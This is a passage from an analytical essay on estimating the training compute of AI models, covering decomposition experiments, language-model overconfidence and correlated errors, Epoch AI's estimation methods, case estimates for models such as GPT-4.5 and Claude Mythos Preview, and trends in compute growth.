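Part of this improvement may have come from caution rather than from thinking about the parts. One of the successful rules is eᶜ / (eᶜ + eᵇ). Because b and c lie between 0 and 1, it always gives a probability between about 27 and 73 percent. This range protects poor forecasters from confident mistakes but also limits how confident good forecasters can be. Gomez and colleagues report that the rules helped the worst participants and hurt the best. The experiment also scored forecasts on only three outcomes, however many people made them.

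### Confidence

The margin rule depends on knowing an estimate's typical error, and both people and language models judge their own errors badly. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who guessed directly expected 38.9 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 10.9 percent were. People who used decomposition were slightly less confident but still heavily overconfident, expecting 32.6 percent of their answers to be that close when only 9.0 percent were.

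For language models, the corresponding test is FermiEval, which Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built from Science Olympiad questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). They asked each model for a range, in whole powers of ten, that should contain the answer with a stated probability. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99 percent of the time did so only about 65 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini hardly widened its ranges when the researchers asked for more certainty:

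| Confidence requested | Share of GPT-4o-mini's ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|
| 90% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% |

If the errors follow a normal curve, these results mean that GPT-4o-mini's typical error was 1.8 times what its 90 percent ranges implied and 2.8 times what its 99 percent ranges implied. An estimator who underestimated their typical error by the same factors would claim 98 percent confidence in a conclusion when the margin was twice their assumed error. The correct confidence would be between 76 and 86 percent.

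Epstein and colleagues largely corrected the problem by measuring how far the answers to other questions fell outside the models' ranges and widening all the ranges accordingly. This brought coverage close to the stated level. The correction requires a set of similar questions with known answers, which someone estimating the compute needed for a human-level system doesn't have.

### Thirty answers from the same model

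A common way to improve a rough estimate is to average several. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and 11 had fewer than 15 billion. The main set of 529 questions came from a collection published with *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021), which introduced Fermi problems as a test for AI.

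The models were poor estimators. A single answer was within half an order of magnitude of the truth on 12 to 34 percent of the questions, depending on the model, and wrong by more than a factor of 100 on 30 to 63 percent. Taking the geometric mean of thirty answers from the same model barely helped, reducing the error by a median of 1.7 percent and by 5.4 percent at most.

To explain this, Fortuna and Bertalanič split the log error of each answer into three parts:

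e = μ + c + u

The model's average error over all questions is μ, the additional error shared by all its answers to a given question is c, and the remaining error in each answer is u. Averaging N independently sampled answers to a question divides the variance of u by N but does not change μ or c. In the median model, c made up 90.6 percent of the variance, so averaging thirty answers reduced the variance only about as much as averaging 1.1 answers with fully independent errors would.

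Once the researchers subtracted the error that the answers shared, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, as averaging requires. Without the shared error, averaging thirty answers would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent.

Part of the shared error was a tendency, found in all 15 models, to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. For the median model, the switch from overestimating to underestimating came at about 2 million. The tendency varied in strength, but a model in the middle of the range would underestimate a quantity of 10¹² by almost two orders of magnitude. This tendency accounted for only 17 percent of the variance in c.

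Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. A team of five models of similar accuracy had an error 6.6 percent lower than teams of copies of just one of those models, but it did not beat the best of the five. Letting copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own hardly improved accuracy. Their disagreement fell by 93 percent over three rounds, but their shared error stayed the same.

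Fortuna and Bertalanič note that errors in the answer key could also look like shared error. They flagged 5.5 percent of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer, and removing these made little difference. The result varied more with the type of question. On 15 questions about how many objects a container held, averaging reduced one model's error by 21.7 percent, because its answers to the same question differed more.

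These were small models, and the researchers had switched off their thinking modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) has the most comparable results for stronger models. It tested larger models and reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. To prevent the models from recalling answers, it used 178 statistics for randomly chosen groups, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood.

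A model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of five records drawn at random from the group. o4-mini was closer to the truth than such an average on 74 percent of the health statistics, 51 percent of the finance statistics and 37 percent of the pay statistics. A model's confidence had little to do with its accuracy. Many of these quantities vary by much less than a factor of ten, so the study tests general knowledge and calibration more than order-of-magnitude reasoning.

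None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026. Longer reasoning or the ability to look up each factor could reduce the shared error, but Fortuna and Bertalanič say both are untested. They also cite earlier work in which more capable models made more strongly correlated errors on questions with a fixed set of answers, which is a reason to expect the problem to persist.

### Whether errors cancel

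"The errors cancel" can mean that errors cancel when someone averages estimates from several people or attempts, or that errors in the factors cancel within a single estimate.

Results from people and from language models agree on the effect of averaging. The 99-fold error in the 1988 experiment was the error of the group's geometric mean, so the group shared an error that remained after any individual errors had cancelled out. In the 1994 experiment, at least three quarters of the direct guesses were too low for auto accidents, land area, trousers and the coin, and no quantity had as large a majority of guesses that were too high.

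Some of the errors within a single estimate cancel out. In *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions either directly or by estimating probabilities conditional on a related event. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the test, apparently because combining the parts reduced random errors.

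Such cancelling only slows the growth of error. If the errors of the factors are independent, the product is at least as uncertain as its most uncertain factor. In the Argentine immigrants problem, the middle half of the direct guesses spanned 1 order of magnitude, as did the middle half of the estimates for each part, but the middle half of the final products spanned 2.14 orders of magnitude. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that the errors were not independent. Decomposition could also bias the estimates. At least three quarters of the decomposed estimates were too high in the problems about Argentine immigrants, athletic shoes and wheat.

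In a similar test, Fortuna and Bertalanič asked a group of five language models to list factors, which a calculator then multiplied. This removed arithmetic mistakes, but the error grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5 to 66.9 percent. When the factors are wrong, their product can be much further from the truth than a single bad guess. Giving each model a different template for breaking down the problem seemed to help slightly, but the gain could have been chance once the researchers accounted for the number of methods they had tried.

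The large gains from decomposition therefore seem to come mainly from replacing a number people judge very badly with numbers they know better. When the remaining errors are random, they partly cancel, which also improves the estimate.

### From almanac questions to new technology

Estimates of AI compute easily meet MacGregor and Armstrong's first condition, because nobody has an intuition for 10²⁵ operations. A decomposed estimate is therefore probably better than a direct guess. Its accuracy depends on the other two conditions, and experiments with almanac questions provide little evidence about whether compute estimates meet them.

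An almanac question usually has a decomposition that is correct by definition. For example, the number of immigrants is the population multiplied by the share that immigrated. A forecast about a new technology needs a model of how the technology works, and that model may be wrong, as Kelvin's was. The almanac experiments did not test whether people can choose the right model.

The parts of an estimate may also be as poorly known as the whole. Most Americans know their country's population to within a factor of 2, but no one has observed how much compute a human-level system needs. MacGregor and Armstrong's check compares how much people disagree about the parts and about the whole, so it would miss this problem if experts shared a mistaken assumption. For example, by 1895 Kelvin and King agreed that the Earth was 24 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old.

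Unlike volunteers guessing the number of bank failures, forecasters also often have a stake in the answer. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study of 62 large rail projects in which the median forecast of first-year demand was 96 percent too high. That is an error of only 0.3 orders of magnitude, but the errors consistently favoured building the railway, so averaging more forecasts of the same kind would not have removed the bias.

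The experiments understate how accurate some estimates can be, because their participants worked from memory, in a single session, on subjects they had not chosen. An analyst can spend months on one number and look up recorded quantities, such as the speed of a chip or the price of electricity. Estimates built mostly from such quantities should do better than the factor of 6 in the 1994 experiment, but there is no similar reason to expect better accuracy from estimates that depend on a quantity nobody has measured.

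## Estimating the training compute of undisclosed models

Outsiders can look up some of the factors needed to estimate an undisclosed model's training compute. Chip makers publish the speeds of their chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings that house them. But developers usually say little about how many chips they used or how long the training run lasted.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes training compute estimates in a database of more than 3,000 AI systems. When a developer reports a model's total training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. For other models, *Estimation*, a page in the database's documentation, describes three methods for estimating it.

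### Chips and training time

If the hardware is known, the calculation is

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

For example, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image generator ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch assumes 30 percent utilisation:

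2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The estimator has to guess the utilisation, but large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent, so a guess in the middle of that range will be wrong by a factor of about 1.3 at most. The number format can matter more, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. OpenAI did not give the format for ImageGPT, and Epoch AI assumes 16-bit numbers because a large company trained it in 2020. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100, Epoch says the missing details could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

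### Parameters and tokens

The second method counts the operations directly. A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

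If the developer trains on the same data more than once, each pass counts toward the compute estimate. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only the active parameters count.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI lists it at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are available because it doesn't require guessing utilisation. The factor of 6 is an approximation, though. Epoch adds up the operations layer by layer for the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short formula, with 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, 1.4 times as much. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters that the model looks up in a table instead of multiplying. Such tables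 hold a much smaller share of the parameters in a large model.

### Benchmark scores

When a developer publishes neither the hardware nor the size of the model, Epoch can work backwards from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests:

1. Collect the benchmark scores of models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that gives the score expected at each level of compute.
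3. Take the undisclosed model's score on each benchmark and find the level of compute at which the curve reaches it.
4. Use the median of the results.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out one model with known compute, fitting the curves to the others, and then estimating the model it had left out. Three of the results were:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error ratio |
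|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. This suggests a typical error of about 0.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 2.5. That is good for a method that uses no information about the training run, and much better than the factor of 6 that volunteers achieved on almanac questions. But it is too coarse to show whether a model close to a threshold is above or below it. For example, the estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B is above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in European law, while the true figure is below it.

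The test may also overstate the method's accuracy. It can only use models with known compute, but the method is meant for models from secretive developers, who may have better training methods and so need less compute to reach the same score. If so, the curves would overestimate their compute. Epoch reduces this problem by excluding known models that are less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family, but says the undisclosed models were probably more efficient still. Estimates for the undisclosed models would therefore all tend to be too high, and leaving out one disclosed model at a time would not reveal this error.

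The estimates are also less reliable near the top of the curve, which is almost flat, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. On a standard curve of this type, going from 90 to 95 percent takes 1.8 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as going from 50 to 60 percent. Epoch does not use the method for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because the extra computation they use when answering may change the relationship between scores and training compute.

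Estimates made this way cannot serve as evidence of how benchmark scores depend on compute. Suppose a researcher plots scores against compute for ten models with known compute, and the points typically lie 0.4 orders of magnitude from the curve. The researcher then adds ten models whose compute was estimated from that curve. The new points lie on the curve by construction, so the typical distance falls to 0.28 and the relationship looks tighter without any new evidence. If the added models were unusually efficient, the graph would not show it. Epoch AI therefore says to exclude these estimates from such studies, and its database records how each figure was estimated so that users can filter out the ones made this way.

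### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence ratings, each corresponding to a 90 percent interval. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is half the interval's width on that scale divided by 1.645.

| Rating | 90% interval | Typical error (OOM) | The same as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 0.30 | 2 |
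| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 0.61 | 4 |
| Speculative | within a factor of about 31 | 0.91 | 8 |

Epoch can still rate an estimate Confident if the utilisation figure is missing. If another detail is also missing, the rating may drop to Likely, and an estimate based mostly on plausible ranges for unreported chips and training time is usually rated Speculative. The rating covers a model's whole entry, including its parameters and training data, and reflects the most uncertain part, so it can understate how well Epoch knows the compute.

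The documentation uses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as an example of a Speculative estimate. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and labels the estimate "low-precision", a better grade than Speculative. The estimate is only 0.32 orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP. If it has the typical error of a Speculative estimate, the margin rule gives only a 64 percent chance that GPT-4's training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

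The details behind the estimate justify more confidence than that. Transformer's news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at 30 to 50 percent utilisation the total comes to between 1.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP only if utilisation were less than about 16 percent. If the leak is accurate, GPT-4 almost certainly exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, and most of the remaining doubt is about the leak. Epoch's own estimate also relies on secondhand reports, possibly the same ones, so its agreement with the leak adds little evidence.

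Inflection's statements about its own models provide a partial check on estimates of GPT-4's training compute. The company reported using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Inflection-2, and later said that the better Inflection-2.5 had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. If Inflection-2.5 needed at least as much compute as its predecessor, as Epoch AI assumes, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Inflection did not develop GPT-4 and may itself have relied on an estimate of that model's compute.

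Developers rarely correct outside estimates, but Anthropic did so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Interconnects' newsletter article *GPT-4.5* reports that Anthropic contacted its writer to say that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 an hour for an H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100, $40 million buys 20 million chip-hours. With a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip and 35 percent utilisation, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the same remark about cost, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

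### Two figures for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its training compute. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times its figure for GPT-4. Epoch appears to have estimated this from benchmark scores, because it groups GPT-4.5 with models it estimated that way.

In a separate analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI instead estimated GPT-4.5's chip count and training time, saying it had more evidence about these than about the model's total FLOP. Its 10th to 90th percentile ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. Epoch based the number of chips on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. It thinks the training probably ran from May to September.

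The analysis converts these figures into dollars, but converting them to FLOP is simple. The table below gives FLOP estimates calculated from Epoch's inputs, assuming 16-bit numbers and 35 percent utilisation. The middle row uses geometric means.

| | H100s | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40,000 | 90 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Middle | 63,000 | 122 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| High | 100,000 | 165 | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |

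If the errors in the two inputs are independent, the product's 10th and 90th percentiles are closer together, at about 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 4.0 × 10²⁶.

The middle figure is 3.6 times the one in Epoch's list, a difference of 0.56 orders of magnitude. A total as low as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would imply a utilisation of only 21 percent even for the smallest cluster and shortest training time, and 10 percent for the middle case.

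The two figures are statistically compatible, since they differ by a factor of 3.6 and the 90 percent interval for the benchmark method's errors extends to a factor of 5.0. The hardware figure is probably more accurate because it uses evidence about the training run itself, while the benchmark method had to extrapolate beyond the largest models with known compute. If GPT-4.5 gained less from its compute than the curves predict, the benchmark method would underestimate that compute.

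The hardware figure also has a weakness, because it assumes that the Arizona cluster trained GPT-4.5. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the model needed more compute than one cluster had available, so OpenAI trained it across several. OpenAI may therefore have used more chips than the Arizona site held. Training across sites can also lower utilisation, because the chips have to wait for data from further away, and this would reduce the total compute.

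### Did GPT-5 use less than GPT-4.5?

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, each new number in the GPT series had typically meant about 100 times more training compute, and people expected another large increase. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have put GPT-5 at about 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 used less than its immediate predecessor. If that is right, extrapolating from the name gives a figure at least 9 times too high using the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, or at least 33 times too high using the benchmark estimate.

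Epoch's argument starts from the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further to answer well, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed post-training methods for reasoning models that made tripling the post-training compute at least as useful as tripling the pre-training compute. Tripling post-training also took far less additional compute, because it was such a small part of the total.

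Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. On its rough figures, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training, reducing the total cost by a factor of about 9. It warns that the tenfold reduction in pre-training is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

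This explains how OpenAI could have beaten GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it would choose to. It could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or kept post-training a smaller model until the total compute was just as large. Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Scaling up post-training requires experiments and specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding, so Epoch believes OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

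The argument is plausible, but it concerns OpenAI's incentives and gives neither a count of the chips that trained GPT-5 nor a total in FLOP. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ends in mid-2025 and has no row for GPT-5. The benchmark method can't provide an estimate either, because Epoch does not use it for reasoning models.

The strength of the claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 depends on how much GPT-4.5 used. Suppose that GPT-5 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for the earlier GPT-4o, and that the comparison between the two models has a typical error of 0.4 orders of magnitude. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the margin is only 0.11 orders of magnitude, and the chance that GPT-5 used less is 61 percent. If GPT-4.5 used 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the margin is 0.66 and the chance is 95 percent. Epoch's statement that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more is reasonable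 given its hardware evidence, but not given the figure in its list.

A small model can still take a lot of compute to train. With 250 billion active parameters and 300 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (250 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10¹²) = 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. That is an unlikely amount of text, about 19 times what Llama 3.1-405B was trained on, but low prices and fast answers don't rule it out, because they mostly reflect the number of active parameters.

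The answer also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI's claim is only about the final training run. It thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that a larger model generates training text for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 had generated text for GPT-5 and its own training compute counted towards GPT-5's total, GPT-5 would have used more compute by definition.

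### Models released in 2026

As of September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There may well have been larger runs, since developers have disclosed too little about many newer models for anyone to make a firm estimate.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a figure of "~100K+" for the Grace Blackwell NVLink72 hardware used to train it. The article refers to this hardware as server racks, but its headline refers to GPUs, the chips inside them. A rack holds 72 GPUs, so the two readings differ by 1.86 orders of magnitude.

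Huang must have meant GPUs, not racks. A hundred thousand racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which together would equal 18 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that this was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

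The chip count does not tell us how long the run lasted. At 35 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 100,000 of these GPUs would perform about 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A 60-day run would give 4.5 × 10²⁶ and a 180-day run 1.4 × 10²⁷. Astra may therefore have used more compute than Grok 4, but the chip count does not show that it did.

For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, outsiders had even less information. An informal figure of about 10²⁷ FLOP circulated online that spring. One version of the calculation started from the 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity that a leading AI company had in late 2025, of which perhaps 300 megawatts could go to a single training run. That would power 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at about a kilowatt each. A more cautious version assumed that Anthropic used a third of a 500,000-chip Amazon site, at lower utilisation.

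| | From power | From a third of one site |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 chips | 300,000 | 167,000 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s, 8-bit) | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| Length of run | 90 days | 90 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI's later estimates support some of these inputs. Epoch estimates that a Trainium2 draws 871 watts, including its share of the other computing equipment, so 300 megawatts would power about 344,000 chips. It also estimates that Amazon's Indiana site had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic's total capacity was about 1.4 gigawatts, with a 90 percent interval of 1.0 to 1.9. The 1.4 gigawatt figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, so it is a rival's estimate. The memo implies that Anthropic had about 75 percent of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's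 reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. One explanation is that much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, in which case fewer chips may have been available when training began.

Epoch's estimates don't show how many of the chips trained Mythos or for how long. Both versions assume a three-month run, so their agreement on its length is not evidence for it. Both also assume 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the chips would run at half the speed and both totals would halve.

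Developers also may not devote so much hardware to one model. In the Transformer article, Epoch's Josh You estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. He says it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up around half of its GPUs for three months, because the company also needs them for experiments and for serving users. The calculation for Mythos assumes a smaller share, about a fifth (300 megawatts out of 1.4 gigawatts), but Anthropic faced the same trade-off.

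Both figures for Mythos would count as Speculative under Epoch's definitions. They cannot establish whether Mythos used more compute than Grok 4, because the lower figure equals Grok 4's and the higher one exceeds it by only 0.38 orders of magnitude. Under the margin rule, the chance that Mythos used more than 10²⁶ FLOP is 78 percent with the lower figure and 88 percent with the higher.

The hardware makes it more likely that Mythos exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP than those percentages suggest. At 40 percent utilisation, a 90-day run below that level would have used fewer than 25,000 Trainium2 chips, less than 4 percent of those at the Indiana site. Anthropic also told Interconnects in early 2025 that its future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos therefore probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the total was closer to 3 × 10²⁶ or 3 × 10²⁷.

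## How fast training compute grows

Outsiders cannot estimate the training compute of Claude Mythos Preview to within a factor of ten, but they give much more precise estimates of growth across the industry, because a trend across many models can be estimated more precisely than the compute of any one model. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Published growth rates still range from about 2 to about 12 times a year, mostly because researchers have chosen different models and periods.

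### The published rates

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is an 11.5-fold increase each year, which OpenAI rounded to 10. The post's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows a 300,000-fold increase from a 2012 image classifier to a 2017 Go-playing system. OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and aimed to estimate the compute for each within a factor of 2 or 3.

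Growth soon fell below OpenAI's trend. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) cites a finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown 550-fold in the 31 months between them. The extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 370, or 2.6 orders of magnitude, although the individual estimates behind it were probably accurate to within half an order of magnitude.

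Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems released between 1952 and 2022. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and every 5.7 months after that. They identified a separate group of very large models, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months.

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with three times as many estimates, up to May 2024. It found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models and 5.3 a year for models that were among the ten largest when released. Growth in the second group slowed to a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018. Epoch recommended summarising these results as growth by a factor of 4 to 5 a year.

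| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 compute-heavy results | 2012–2017 | 11.5 | 1.06 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular models | 2010–2022 | 4.3 | 0.63 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large models | 2015–2022 | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1 | 0.61 |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3 | 0.72 |
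| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

### Why the rates differ

OpenAI's figure described its period fairly well. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 31 models from that period in their own dataset and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 6.2. For December 2017 to February 2022, they got 4.5 months. A single line fitted to both periods gave 5.7 months, which is slower growth than in either period alone. This is because the first period's line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the second's starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower.

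Much of the difficulty comes from two systems released in 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than any earlier system. They make growth look faster in OpenAI's period, because they fall near its end, and slower in later periods that begin around their release. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.2 times a year since 2018 excludes them, and including them lowers it to 3.3. Epoch says it excluded them because most of their compute went, unusually, into simulating games to produce training data, but it acknowledges that the result depends on this choice.

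Which models count as very large is also partly a matter of judgement. Sevilla and colleagues first picked the group by eye and then chose a statistical cut-off that would select it. They say they are not confident that the group is distinct. Epoch AI replaced it with the ten largest models at any given time. This definition is less sensitive to outliers and gives a higher estimate of growth.

Growth also depends on the type of model. Epoch found that compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about twice as fast as for notable models in general. Language models started small and caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around 2020. After that, growth among the ten largest language models slowed to a factor of about 5 a year. Extrapolating the 9.5 rate would have wrongly assumed that the catching up would continue.

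### Why a trend can be known better than its points

Even two models can give a usable growth rate if they are far enough apart in time. If compute estimates for two models ten years apart are each typically off by 0.5 orders of magnitude, the difference between them is typically off by √2 × 0.5 = 0.71 orders of magnitude. Over ten years, that adds an error of only 0.07 orders of magnitude a year to the growth rate.

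More models reduce the error further. The standard error of a fitted slope, meaning its typical error from random scatter, is

SE = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where σ is the typical distance of a model from the line in orders of magnitude, tᵢ is the release date of model i in years, and t̄ is the average date. For n models spread evenly over T years, this is approximately

SE ≈ σ√12 / (T√n)

Suppose 100 models span ten years, each compute estimate has an independent error of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and the models otherwise lie exactly on the line. The standard error of the slope is then 0.5 × 3.46 / (10 × 10) = 0.017 orders of magnitude a year. Growth of 4.5 times a year is a slope of about 0.65, so the 95 percent interval is only about 4.2 to 4.9 times a year.

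Real models do not lie on a line, because developers train small models as well as large ones. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to 98 models from 2010 to 2022, a sample close in size to the example's. Their 95 percent interval for the doubling time is 5.0 to 6.2 months, or growth of 3.8 to 5.3 times a year. That corresponds to a standard error of about 0.035 orders of magnitude per year, twice the figure in the example. By the same formula, this standard error implies that the models typically lie about 1.2 orders of magnitude from the line. Most of that scatter is real variation between models, so better estimates of each model's compute would barely improve the estimated trend.

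The formula also explains why AlphaGo mattered so much. Moving the last model up by one order of magnitude raises the slope by 0.08 orders of magnitude a year when there are 15 models spread over five years, but by only 0.006 when there are 100 models over ten years.

But a small standard error does not guarantee a good forecast. To check its rate, Epoch AI started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and projected growth of 4 times a year to December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. This gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra. But Epoch had already used Gemini Ultra to fit the trend, so a fairer test uses only models from before mid-2020. For these, Epoch found growth of 3.2 times a year among notable models and 6.9 times among the ten largest. Projected to December 2023, the slower rate gives about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 3 times too low, and the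 faster rate gives about 2.7 × 10²⁶, more than 5 times too high. Both forecasts are within an order of magnitude of the estimate, but they differ by a factor of 15, much more than you would expect from their standard errors.

### When the errors drift

A shared error doesn't affect the estimated growth rate if it shifts every estimate by the same factor, but it biases the rate if it changes over time.

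Suppose training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude, but recent estimates share an upward error that rises steadily from zero to 0.5 orders of magnitude over two years. The error adds 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, so compute appears to grow by a factor of about 8 a year over that period. An equal downward error would make it appear to grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

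If the drift affects only the last two years of the ten-year example, it barely changes the long-term trend. The fitted slope moves by about 0.026 orders of magnitude a year, which changes the rate from 4.5 to either 4.8 or 4.2. The long-term rate can therefore be nearly right while the recent rate, which matters more for a forecast, is badly wrong.

Published intervals do not cover this kind of error. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates by multiplying each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, but they drew a separate number for each model, so the errors mostly cancelled out.

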